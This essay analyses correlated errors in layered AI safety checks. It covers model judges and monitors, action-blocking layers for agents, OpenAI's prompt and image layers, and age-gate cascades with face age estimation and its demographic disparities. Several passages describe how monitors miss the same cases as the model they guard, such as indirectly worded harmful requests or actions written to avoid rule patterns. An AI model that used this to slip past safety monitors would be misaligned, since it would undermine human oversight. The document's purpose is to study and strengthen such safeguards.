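*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when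 they came from different companies, so replacing both classifiers with more accurate models could make their remaining mistakes overlap more.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't apply directly to moderation, because a classifier that can only block or allow has just one wrong answer for each item, so two such classifiers always agree when both are wrong. For a cascade, we need to know how often both stages are wrong at once.

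Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. The average φ between pairs was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average φ)

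With *k* = 9 models, the result is 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise it above 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%.

These figures probably overstate the problem for clear-cut moderation decisions, because Kohli chose many items on which people disagree and counted a model as wrong whenever it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. But other studies found similar results on different tasks. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges of online shopping data were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared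 errors. Buying the second stage from another company therefore seems to reduce shared errors without eliminating them.

Chatbots' safety failures are also concentrated on a small set of prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) ran 6,000 prompts through seven models, which gave harmful responses 3.7% of the time. If the models had failed independently at that rate, at least one would have failed on about 1,380 prompts, and almost certainly there would have been none on which all seven failed. Instead, at least one model failed on only 509 prompts, and all seven failed on 18. On another 43, all three models in Google's Gemma family failed and no others did, as one would expect if the three share a base or training data.

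### Correlated errors between safety classifiers

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports the most direct test of layered safety checks. The checks decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One layer consists of 174 rules that search the action's text for patterns, and the others are language models that read the action and give a verdict. Yang ran all the layers on 560 actions that should be blocked.

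Two of the models, both versions of Anthropic's Claude, each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rule layer missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these Claude models both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing that model with the rules therefore left far fewer actions undetected than pairing it with the other Claude model, even though the rules were less accurate, because the rules worked in a different way. Using language models from different companies made little difference.

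Improving one layer doesn't always improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the rules combined with any three language models stopped no more actions than before. The new rules caught only actions that those models already caught.

Yang estimated the near-zero correlation between rules and models from a few joint misses, and a formal test did not establish independence. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write actions that avoid them. Even a layer that fails independently can be too weak to help much, and the rule layer missed 53% of a set of actions outside its main coverage.

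Yang also estimated how much of the correlation between language models came from some actions being harder. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses, so these data can't separate hard cases from shared weaknesses. The distinction matters for fixing the problem, though not for predicting how much gets through. A different base model may remove a shared weakness but will help less with a case that every model finds hard.

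A chatbot's refusals are another safety layer, and they can miss the same requests as the classifiers around it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven safety monitors on 647 harmful requests in several wordings. Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that the chatbot refused than of those it answered. The chatbot and the monitors both relied on how openly a request stated its harmful aim, so they tended to miss the same requests. Fifteen of the 21 pairs of monitors also missed requests together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

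Karne then compared single monitors and pairs at the same rate of false alarms. Of 344 requests that the chatbot answered in some wordings but refused in blunter ones, the best pair missed 108 and the best single monitor missed 116. Adding a second monitor therefore achieved very little more than lowering the threshold on the first would have. Retraining one monitor on the same requests in several wordings was more effective, raising its recall on requests the chatbot would answer from 24% to 89%.

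### The two layers of ChatGPT Images 2.0

Unlike most company publications, OpenAI's results for ChatGPT Images 2.0 include the number of violating images that two layers both missed. The prompt layer uses text classifiers, and the image layer uses a reasoning model. Besides the standard mode, whose counts appeared earlier, OpenAI tested a thinking mode, which reasons and can search the web before producing an image.

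| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Prompt layer missed | 156 (22.8%) | 242 (52.2%) |
| Image layer missed | 87 (12.7%) | 107 (23.1%) |
| Both missed, predicted by independence | 19.8 | 55.8 |
| Both missed, observed | 27 | 58 |

The predictions come from multiplying the two miss rates. In the standard mode, for example, 22.8% × 12.7% × 685 is about 20. In both modes, the layers missed slightly more images together than predicted. The correlation was φ = 0.08 in the standard mode and 0.02 in the thinking mode, compared with a median of 0.34 for Yang's pairs of language models. If the layers were independent, a gap as large as the standard mode's would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

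A likely reason for the low correlation is that the layers use different evidence. The prompt layer checks only the user's request. A harmless-sounding request can produce an obviously violent picture, which the image layer can catch. In other cases the picture is ambiguous but the request makes the intention clear. The layers also use different kinds of model, but they aren't entirely separate, because the image layer's reasoning model also checks the text that goes into the generator.

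#### How far the figures can be trusted

An AI grader decided which images broke the rules by taking the consensus of ten judgements. If the grader tends to miss the same violations as the image layer, the count will leave out some violating images that both layers missed. Repeating the judgement wouldn't help much, because the same model would tend to repeat its mistake. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias when one model marked another's answers. The marking model accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, especially when the other model came from the same company.

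The grader can also label a harmless image as violating, which makes two layers that correctly allowed it appear to have failed together. A small number of mistakes in either direction would change the result. If 10 of the 27 joint misses in the standard mode were really harmless, the remaining 17 would match the prediction almost exactly. If the grader had instead overlooked 20 violating images that both layers missed, the true total would be 47, compared with a prediction of 27.

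The thinking mode produced so few violating images on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, for a total of 6,944 images from 3,112 prompts. Several of the 464 violating images may come from the same prompt, and the prompt layer would probably give that prompt the same verdict each time. The 464 images therefore contain less information than 464 separate cases would. All the prompts were designed to cause violations, so the correlation could be different in ordinary use.

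#### Why recall fell in thinking mode

The two layers together caught 96.1% of violating images in the standard mode but only 87.5% in the thinking mode. Yet the share of all generated images that were either harmless or caught was almost the same in both modes, at 99.1% and 99.2%.

OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. As a result, only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The share of images that are violating and undetected is the violation rate multiplied by the joint miss rate:

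- standard mode: 22.0% × 3.9% = 0.87%
- thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% = 0.84%

The thinking mode thus reduced violating images by 70% but undetected ones by only about 4%. The later layers would apparently have caught nearly all the violations it prevented. If it had prevented violations at random, the layers would have missed about 18 of the remaining 464 images, but they missed 58. Each mode had so few undetected images that the true reduction in them could be considerably larger than 4%, or zero.

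The fall in the prompt layer's recall supports this explanation. Both modes received the same prompts, so the prompts as a whole were equally hard to classify. But the set of prompts that still led to a violating image changed, and the prompt layer had trouble with those. Karne's study similarly found that the requests that get past a model's own safety training are also hard for its monitors.

Grader errors could explain part of the fall. If the grader wrongly labels 0.3% of harmless images as violating, those errors would account for about 7 of the 685 images in the standard mode and 19 of the 464 in the thinking mode, and both layers would appear to miss most of them. Thinking-mode images may also be harder for the image layer to check if they are more detailed.

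The prompt and image layers can therefore be nearly independent of each other while both are correlated with the image generator. This is a reason to doubt the earlier 2.4% estimate for ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards, which was calculated as if the model and its monitor fail independently. The true figure could well be higher.

### What correlation changes in a policy switch

In a policy switch, the figure that matters is the downstream classifier's error rate among the people the gate got wrong. Its average error rate can be a poor substitute, as the published results for other pairs of stages show:

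| First stage, then second stage | Second stage's miss rate overall | Second stage's miss rate on cases the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt layer, then image layer (OpenAI, standard mode) | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| Prompt layer, then image layer (OpenAI, thinking mode) | 23.1% | 24.0% |
| Rules, then a language model (Yang) | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| One language model, then another (Yang) | 10.5% | 49.2% |

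The overall rate would be a tolerable estimate for the first three pairs, but it would be too low by a factor of almost five for the last.

In the leak formula, this figure is *a*. The earlier example set it at 20% with a gate that missed 12% of minors, which gave a total leak of 3.3%. If a company measured that 20% on requests from a random sample of minors, but the rate among the minors the gate misses is 40%, the total leak is 5.7%. This can happen even when the gate and the downstream classifier both perform as well as their own tests suggested.

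The size of the difference probably depends on whether the two stages use the same evidence. Some of the signals ChatGPT's gate uses, such as the age of the account, reveal little about whether a particular message is dangerous, so a mistake about the user's age has no obvious connection with a mistake about content. The topics a person discusses, however, are evidence for both stages. A teenager who writes like an adult may be harder for the gate to identify, and may also word a risky request in a way that the downstream classifier mistakes for a professional question.

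The two classifiers' errors overlap much more when both judge age from the same face. Suppose the gate classifies a 16-year-old in an uploaded photograph as an adult. Some rules, such as the ban on sexual images of minors, apply whatever the gate decides, but to enforce that ban the downstream classifier has to judge the person's age from the same photograph. If the 16-year-old looks 22, both classifiers are likely to be wrong, and a more accurate downstream classifier will help only if it is also better at judging age.

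The same reasoning applies to appeals. If ChatGPT mistakes an adult for a minor because of their behaviour, the adult can send a selfie, which is new evidence, so the second check has a good chance of correcting the first. If an age gate misjudges someone because their face looks young, a second check based on a selfie is likely to repeat the error, and an identity document would be better evidence.

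A company that compares downstream classifiers only under the correct rules could pick the worse one. Suppose that classifier A leaks 1% of forbidden requests from minors the gate catches and 40% from those it misses, while classifier B leaks 2% and 20%. A leaks half as much as B when the gate is right. But if the gate misses 12% of minors, A's total leak rate is 5.7% and B's is 4.2%.

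## Whose age is misjudged, and what the cascade does with the disparity

A gate that misses 12% of minors overall may miss 5% of one group and 30% of another. The best public evidence on these differences comes from face age estimation. Roblox uses it as its gate, and Persona uses it when an adult appeals to OpenAI with a selfie.

### Why average error is a poor guide

Companies that sell face age estimation usually report its mean absolute error, as Roblox did with its figure of 1.4 years. A program with a smaller average error can still put more people on the wrong side of an age cutoff. Suppose one program estimates that every 17-year-old is 19, and another that every 17-year-old is 14. The first has the smaller average error, 2 years instead of 3, but with a cutoff of 18 it classifies them all as adults, while the second correctly classifies them all as minors.

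Real software shows the same mismatch. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested programs for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On office portraits of girls aged 14 to 17, Unissey's program had an average error of 3.7 years, slightly lower than the 3.9 years for Nominder's. Yet Unissey's program estimated that 12.7% of the girls were 25 or older, compared with 2.1% for Nominder's.

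A single error rate for all minors can also be misleading, because the errors are concentrated near the age limit. One program from ROC, an American company, judged 2% of 14-year-olds to be 25 or older, but 10% of 17-year-olds. A test with few 17-year-olds would make the program look much safer than it is.

### How NIST tests face age estimation

NIST tested age estimation in 2014 and again in a May 2024 report on six algorithms. Its August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms from 20 developers. On the same set of visa photographs, the lowest average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in May 2024 and 2.6 in August 2025.

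The photographs come from government files:

| Source | Images | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Visa applications at US consulates in Mexico | 6.2 million | Mostly live captures, some photographs of prints |
| Arrests in the United States | 1.5 million | Mostly sharp and well lit |
| Applications at US immigration offices | 1.1 million | Dedicated lighting, plain background, no glasses |
| US border crossings | 2.7 million | Webcam, with turned heads and uneven light |

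NIST uses the immigration-office photographs to compare men and women born in each of six regions of Africa, Asia and Europe, for 12 groups in all. It uses country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, so it leaves out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the United States, Britain and France. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about, for example, Black teenagers born in America.

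The main test imitates a shop that asks for ID from anyone who looks under 25. A *false positive* in this test is a person under 18 whom the software judges to be 25 or older, which in an age gate would be a missed minor. A *false negative* is an adult whom it judges to be under 25. That adult has to prove their age some other way, and becomes a misplaced adult if they can't. The cutoff is seven years above the legal age because estimates are often off by a few years. NIST's current report cards, such as NIST (2026) on a program from Innovatrics, also include results for a legal age of 18.

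These tests use stored photographs, so they don't measure what happens when someone holds a phone at a bad angle, tries again or wears a disguise. Persona had no algorithm in the August 2025 update, so NIST's figures show what is typical of the technology, but not how Persona's software performs.

### Which groups the software misjudges

Among the six algorithms of May 2024, the share of 17-year-olds judged to be 25 or older ranged from 4.7% to 35%, averaged over the 12 groups. By August 2025, the share was 1.9% for the best algorithm and 52% for the worst. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate in the under-25 test was 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, in the May 2026 update. It also reports that differences between groups are shrinking among the newest algorithms.

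The best scores still differ by group. *FATE*, an April 2025 talk by Hanaoka, gave average errors from 1.8 years for East European men to 3.3 years for East African women. Ten months later, a new program from ROC set the records for West African women, at 2.9 years, and West African men, at 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the rankings change with the ages, groups, image resolution and cutoff that matter to the buyer.

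The August 2025 update gives missed-minor rates for all 12 groups. This table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom three of the newer programs judged to be 25 or older:

| Region of birth | Regula, girls | Regula, boys | Innovatrics, girls | Innovatrics, boys | Yoti, girls | Yoti, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | 9% | 3% | 22% | 6% | 14% | 4% |
| East Africa | 7% | 0.3% | 17% | 2% | 11% | 1.2% |
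| South Asia | 3% | 0.7% | 4% | 1.2% | 12% | 1.6% |
| South-East Asia | 2% | 1.1% | 1% | 0.3% | 14% | 3% |
| East Asia | 1.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 12% | 2% |
| Eastern Europe | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 5% | 0.6% |

West African girls had the highest rate with 25 of the 33 algorithms. Across ages 14 to 17, girls had a higher rate than boys with 30 of the 33. The figures for the smaller groups are uncertain by several percentage points (there were only 316 West African boys aged 17), but a pattern that recurs in so many algorithms is unlikely to be due to chance.

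Innovatrics' program is an especially clear example of how averages can mislead. It passed 4.8% of 17-year-olds when NIST gave each group equal weight, but it passed 22% of West African girls and none of the East European boys.

The cutoff also makes a large difference. In May 2026, Britain's Home Office chose Cognitec to supply age estimation for its immigration system. A Cognitec algorithm submitted to NIST a month earlier consistently judged more than half of West African 16-year-olds to be over 18, according to Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies*. An older Cognitec algorithm, in the August 2025 results, judged only 6% of West African girls of that age, and 1% of the boys, to be 25 or older. The algorithms may differ in quality, but most of the contrast probably comes from the cutoff. A service that sets its cutoff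 at an estimated age of 18 shouldn't expect the error rates in the table above.

Home Office figures put the average error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa at 4.6 years. Human assessment is hardly reliable either, since British officials working without software wrongly identified 755 children as adults in 2025.

#### The same bias can help adults

Software that overestimates a group's age will miss more of that group's minors but mistake fewer of its adults for minors. Regula's program judged 14% of West African women aged 18 to be 25 or older, compared with 0.2% of East European men of that age. This overestimation made the women somewhat more likely to avoid a second check, and it also made West African girls more likely to get through when they shouldn't.

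If estimates for a group are instead less precise, with more errors in both directions, the gate will misclassify more of the group's minors and more of its adults. A systematic overestimate can in principle be subtracted, but reducing imprecision requires better software or better evidence.

### Why the errors differ

#### Training data

The usual explanation for the disparity is that developers train their models on too few faces from some groups. Hanaoka and colleagues expect the pattern of errors to vary between algorithms because each developer collects its own images.

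The disparity varies by algorithm. An older program from Dermalog judged 31% of East European girls aged 17 to be 25 or older but only 7% of West African girls, the reverse of the usual pattern. Two algorithms that Neurotechnology submitted nine months apart are stronger evidence. The first passed 84% of West African boys aged 17 and the second passed 10%, while the rate for East Asian boys barely changed, from 36% to 37%.

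NIST ran both versions on the same photographs, so the West African faces themselves can't have made the earlier error rate unavoidable. We can't tell from this whether new training images made the difference, because Neurotechnology may also have changed the model's design. Either way, a buyer should be sceptical of a vendor that presents a large disparity as a natural limit of the technology.

#### Image quality

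Most of the programs perform worse on poor photographs. On immigration-office portraits, Jumio's program judged 2% of boys and 9% of girls aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older. On border webcam images, the rates were 23% and 43%. Regula's rates rose from 0.3% to 1.1% for boys and from 1.2% to 3.9% for girls. Hanaoka and colleagues haven't worked out how much of the decline in performance comes from blur, exposure or the angle of the head.

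If one group tends to have cheaper phones or darker rooms, these effects would create a disparity even in software that treats equally good photographs alike. Elke Oberg, Cognitec's marketing manager, told Biometric Update that the reasons for bias are "extremely complex and often related to image quality issues". Image quality can explain only part of the bias, because the large gaps in the table come from portraits that immigration offices took with dedicated equipment and lighting.

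#### Skin tone

Even good equipment can expose dark skin badly, so image quality would depend partly on skin tone. The Australian trial observed more wrongful acceptances among darker-skinned people. But NIST doesn't try to measure skin tone from its photographs, because lighting and camera settings change how it appears. Its researchers also point out that a neural network can respond to many other features, such as cheekbones, eyebrows and lips.

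Research on face recognition, a different task, found that skin tone was related to failures to match two photographs of the same person. False matches between different people varied with country of birth independently of skin tone. It is unclear how much of the regional gap in age estimation comes from skin tone itself. A company that tests only for skin tone could easily miss the gap between girls and boys, which NIST found within most of the regions it studied.

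#### How people age

Some people look older or younger than they are. NIST ran the algorithms on almost 2,000 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. The algorithms repeatedly overestimated his age, often by around five years. The error persisted as he got older, and Hanaoka and colleagues don't know why.

Another NIST experiment supports the idea that part of the error is specific to the person. Giving five programs an earlier photograph of the same person, along with that person's age at the time, cut their average errors by 13% to 34%, according to Hanaoka. The average error of Idemia's program, for example, fell from 3.02 years to 1.99.

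Estimates also change with smiling, frowning and glasses, so taking another selfie may fix a borderline result.

A spokesperson for Britain's Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium warned that trauma can change how a child looks, which might make age estimates less reliable for refugees. This is plausible, but NIST's groups don't separate refugees from other people born in the same region. Makeup could explain part of the gap between girls and boys, although NIST didn't test its effect.

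### Age prediction from behaviour

No comparable public evidence exists for gates like ChatGPT's, which estimate age from how people use an account. OpenAI has not published error rates by language, disability, occupation or any other characteristic, so we don't know whether ChatGPT's gate misjudges some groups more than others.

Some of the signals OpenAI lists could lead its model to mistake certain adults for minors. One is the times of day when a person is active, and a nurse on night shifts keeps different hours from most adults. Another is the general topics a person discusses. A teacher who prepares lessons for 14-year-olds, or an adult who returns to school, may ask about much the same things as a teenager. OpenAI's list neither names writing style nor clearly excludes it. If the model also learns from writing style, it could mistake the simpler sentences of a second-language writer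 or an adult with an intellectual disability for those of a child.

The direction of these errors is hard to guess. One model might classify late-night activity as adult and another as teenage, depending on the accounts in its training data. A shift worker might be easier to recognise as an adult because they are online during school hours. These examples are conjectures, but they are reasons to test such groups separately.

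Disparities in behavioural age prediction can't be inferred from NIST's results on faces. A group whose members look older than they are doesn't necessarily behave older online, so a face-based appeal could either correct a disparity in behavioural prediction or make it worse.

### Fair parts can make an unfair whole

The cascade can treat groups differently even when the gate and the downstream classifier, tested separately, each have the same error rates for every group.

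Dwork and Ilvento (2018) examined this general problem in *Fairness Under Composition*. They mostly use *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of each outcome. In one kind of case they consider, two advertisers compete for the same space on a web page. If a shop outbids an employer whenever the viewer is a new parent, new parents will see fewer job advertisements than equally qualified people without children, even if each advertiser's rule is fair for its own task.

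They show that the problem also affects definitions of fairness that compare groups, and that components that look unfair on their own can sometimes be combined into a fair system. Testing one component can therefore make an unfair system look fair or a fair one look unfair.

Suppose each of two filters in a chain wrongly blocks 10% of harmless requests from group A and from group B. If both filters block the same group A requests but different group B requests, the chain wrongly blocks 10% of group A's harmless requests and 20% of group B's. Correlated failure was a weakness when the filters missed harmful content, but here it reduces false alarms for group A.

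A policy switch can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the gate misplaces 5% of adults in both groups. Of the requests that adults are allowed to make, the standard rules wrongly block 2%, and the strict rules block 30% when the company tests them on a random sample from either group. Every published figure is equal. But suppose the adults misplaced in group B tend to phrase things in a way that also triggers the strict rules, so that 60% of their requests fail. The over-block rates would be:

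- group A: 95% × 2% + 5% × 30% = 3.4%
- group B: 95% × 2% + 5% × 60% = 4.9%

The company could find this difference only by testing the strict rules on the people whom its gate actually misplaces.

Later work suggests that testing each stage separately becomes even less reliable when people drop out between stages. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) consider systems in which one decision selects a group and a later one depends on who is in it, such as hiring a team and then promoting its best member. They prove that the whole system can be arbitrarily unfair even when it has only two stages and each is fair. An appeal has some of this structure, because only people the gate has classified as minors reach it.

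### Two groups in one cascade

Now suppose the gate is unfair to begin with. It misplaces 2% of adults in group A and 8% in group B, a ratio of 4. Let the standard rules wrongly block 2% of permitted requests and the strict rules 30%, this time for everyone in both groups. All these figures are assumptions. The over-block rates are:

- group A: 98% × 2% + 2% × 30% = 2.6%
- group B: 92% × 2% + 8% × 30% = 4.2%

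The ratio has shrunk from 4 to about 1.7 because most adults in both groups have the standard rules, which wrongly block 2% of requests from either group.

Now suppose that all the misplaced adults appeal by submitting a selfie, and that the face check fails 5% of those in group A and 15% of those in group B. Then 0.1% of group A stays misplaced (2% × 5%), compared with 1.2% of group B (8% × 15%). Adults in group B are now 12 times as likely to stay misplaced, because the first gate was four times as likely to misplace them and the appeal is three times as likely to fail them.

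| | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced by the gate | 2% | 8% | 4 | 6 points |
| Over-block rate without appeals | 2.6% | 4.2% | 1.7 | 1.7 points |
| Still misplaced after appeals | 0.1% | 1.2% | 12 | 1.1 points |
| Over-block rate after appeals | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.2 | 0.3 points |

The appeal helps both groups, so the ratio of 12 does not mean it was a mistake. Out of 10,000 adults in each group, the appeal restores the standard rules to 190 in group A and 680 in group B, so group B gains more. It leaves 10 people in group A and 120 in group B with the strict rules, so group B also makes up nearly all of the adults whose appeals don't succeed.

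The average over-block rates are then almost equal, but the strict rules still block 30% of permitted requests from the 120 people who remain misplaced, and these people have no obvious remedy left. A company that reported only the averages could say that its service treats the groups alike. The average over-block rate and the number of people still misplaced, given for each group, would together show both the near-equal averages and the remaining harm.

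### When a disparity shrinks and when it grows

In the example, the ratio shrinks when a later stage adds the same error to both groups, and grows when a later stage acts only on people already misplaced and fails those in group B more often. If the appeal had instead failed 15% of the misplaced people in group A and 5% of those in group B, 0.3% of group A and 0.4% of group B would have stayed misplaced, and the ratio would have fallen from 4 to 1.3. An appeal is more likely to lower the ratio this way if it uses different evidence from the gate.

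Some misplaced adults will not appeal. Suppose 90% of them appeal in group A but only 60% in group B, perhaps because fewer people in group B trust the company with a photograph. With the original failure rates, 0.3% of group A and 3.9% of group B would stay misplaced. Group B's rate would be more than 13 times group A's, and most of the adults still misplaced in group B would not have appealed.

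A better downstream classifier can increase the ratio between the groups' over-block rates. If the standard rules wrongly blocked only 0.5% of requests instead of 2%, the over-block rates without appeals would be 1.1% for group A and 2.9% for group B. Both groups would be wrongly blocked less often, but the ratio would rise from 1.7 to 2.6 because the error they share would be smaller relative to the gate's disparity. The difference in percentage points would hardly change. Ratios are useful for finding a disparity but are a poor measure of whether a change has helped.

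More of the disparity also passes through the cascade when the two sets of rules differ more. For adults, the difference in over-block rates equals the difference in misplacement rates multiplied by the gap between the rules. In the example, that is 6 points × 28%, or 1.7 points. If the strict rules blocked everything an adult asked for, the difference would be 5.9 points.

The same reasoning applies to minors. A gate with Regula's error rates at a cutoff of 25 would miss 9% of West African girls aged 17 and none of the East European boys. Under the earlier assumptions, requests for forbidden content leak 1% of the time under the strict rules and 20% for missed minors. The total leak rate would then be 2.7% for the girls and 1% for the boys. For content that the standard rules permit outright, such as the erotica OpenAI planned, the rates would be 9.9% and 1%.

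A cascade that applies mostly the same rules to everyone will reduce the disparity from the gate, while one that opens a whole category of content to adults will pass on nearly all of that disparity.

### Would equal error rates cost minors protection?

One objection to requiring equal error rates is that a company could comply by making its gate worse for the groups it now serves well. NIST's figures show this is a real risk.

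NIST summarises differences between groups with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every group has the same error rate, and it rises as the rates spread out relative to their average. For 17-year-olds and a cutoff of 25, a program from the Chinese company Hangzhuo AIlu had the lowest coefficient of the 33 algorithms, 0.13, but it judged between 34% and 68% of each group to be 25 or older. Regula's program had a coefficient of 0.59 but made that mistake with at most 9% of any group. Every group, including West African girls, would be safer with Regula's program, but someone choosing only for equality would pick Hangzhuo AIlu's.

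Adjusting the cutoff for each group can also leave more minors unprotected. Suppose the gate's scores for adults and minors in group B follow two bell curves of the same width, with averages three standard deviations apart. At the cutoff where the gate misplaces 8% of the adults, it misses about 5.5% of the minors. If the company moves the cutoff until the gate misplaces only 2% of group B's adults, to match group A, it will miss about 17% of group B's minors, leaving about three times as many of them without the strict rules.

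The company could instead match the groups by misplacing 8% of adults in group A as well. That would protect more of group A's minors but put four times as many of its adults under the strict rules. When a gate distinguishes adults from minors less well in one group, moving the cutoffs can't equalise both kinds of error unless the company deliberately makes the gate less accurate for the other group.

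Separate cutoffs also pose a practical problem, because the company would need to know each person's sex or ethnic background, or guess it with another classifier. A wrong guess would lead to the wrong cutoff for the gate, which selects the rules for the downstream classifier.

The objection is much weaker against improving the gate for the group it serves worst. When Neurotechnology cut its error rate for West African boys from 84% to 10%, no other group's rate rose by more than about two points. A company can also raise the cutoff for everyone. Raising it from 25 to 28 in Idemia's best program reduced the share of missed 17-year-olds from 1.9% to 0.7%, averaged over the groups. But the share of adults who needed another check would also rise, from 14% to 19% if people of every age from 18 to 71 used the service equally.

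A maximum error rate for every group would avoid the perverse result with Hangzhuo AIlu's program, because a company couldn't comply by making the gate worse for other people. But only four of the 33 algorithms would have met a limit of 10% of 17-year-olds in each of NIST's 12 groups in August 2025, even with the cutoff at 25.

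## Which rules should apply when age is uncertain

An age gate's estimate is rarely certain. If an account has a 20% chance of belonging to a minor, the service still has to choose which rules to apply. The best choice depends on how bad it would be to apply adult rules to a minor and how bad it would be to apply minors' rules to an adult.

### The cost rule

Let *q* be the probability that a person is under 18, C_adult the cost of a misplaced adult and C_minor the cost of a missed minor. Applying the strict rules is a mistake only if the person is an adult, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C_adult. Applying the standard rules is a mistake only if the person is a minor, so the expected cost is *q* × C_minor. The strict rules are the better choice when:

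*q* × C_minor > (1 − *q*) × C_adult

Rearranging gives the cutoff:

*q* > C_adult / (C_adult + C_minor)

If missing a minor is nine times as bad as treating an adult as a minor, the service should apply the strict rules when the probability that a user is a minor is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Even someone who is 85% likely to be an adult should then get the strict rules. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard derivation and a similar example from banking, where refusing a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate can be rational.

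Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| How many times worse a missed minor is | Apply the strict rules above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Elkan warns against measuring the costs from different baselines, a flaw in the cost table for a well-known set of German loan data. The table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank keeps its money in both cases.

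For an age gate, C_minor should include only the extra harm that a minor suffers under the standard rules compared with the strict ones, not all the harm a chatbot might do to a teenager. If the strict rules prevent only half the harm expected, a ratio of nine falls to 4.5 and the cutoff rises from 10% to 18%. Weak teen protections are therefore a reason to make the gate less cautious, because restricting more adults then does less to protect minors.

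Looser standard rules lower the cutoff. If an adult mode made missing a minor five times as harmful, the cutoff would fall from 10% to about 2%. It would fall less if misclassified adults also lost more, as they probably would.

### Why people disagree about the costs

OpenAI ranks teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom, but the ranking doesn't establish how much weight each should get. Taken literally, it would justify applying the strict rules to anyone with the slightest chance of being a minor, which would cover almost everyone. OpenAI doesn't go that far, so it must accept some risk to teenagers in exchange for adults' freedom, though it hasn't said how much.

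Some of the disagreement is factual. People differ on how often minors the classifier misses run into harmful content and how badly it affects them. The answers also vary with age, but a single C_minor has to cover both a 13-year-old in a romantic role play and a 17-year-old who turns 18 next month.

Better data wouldn't settle the remaining disagreements about how to weigh the harms. Someone who thinks no number of refused short stories could outweigh one suicide will want a cutoff close to zero. People who consider access to lawful material a right won't accept that each adult's loss is small. Privacy critics would add the face scan or ID check to C_adult, and a company may also be weighing cancelled subscriptions and lawsuits.

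A company can also change its own view. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, its head of model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm more precisely, which amounts to giving wrongful refusals more weight. But OpenAI kept extra safeguards in the generator for users it believed were under 18.

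### Why the probabilities need to be calibrated

The cost rule works only if *q* is a real probability. A gate's scores are *calibrated* if they match the true share of minors, so that, for example, 10% of the accounts that score 10% belong to minors. If 30% of those accounts belong to minors, a service with a 10% cutoff takes about three times as much risk as it intended with accounts that score just below the cutoff.

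One common cause of bad calibration is training data with an unrealistic share of minors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in medicine, where developers often train models on groups with a more even balance of sick and healthy patients than in practice. Elkan proves a formula for correcting the scores, and the formula is easiest to follow when written in odds.

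Suppose half the accounts in a gate's training data belong to minors, but only 10% do on the actual service. The odds that an account belongs to a minor are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 9 on the service, so the company has to divide the odds implied by each account's score by nine. A score of 50% then becomes a probability of 10%. If the company skipped this step and applied a 10% cutoff to the original scores, it would put everyone with a corrected probability above 1.2% under the strict rules. That cutoff would be right only if treating a minor as an adult were 81 times as bad as treating an adult as a minor.

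The correction assumes that minors and adults each behave the same way on the service as in the training data. But teenagers who gave an adult birthdate may behave differently from those who told the truth.

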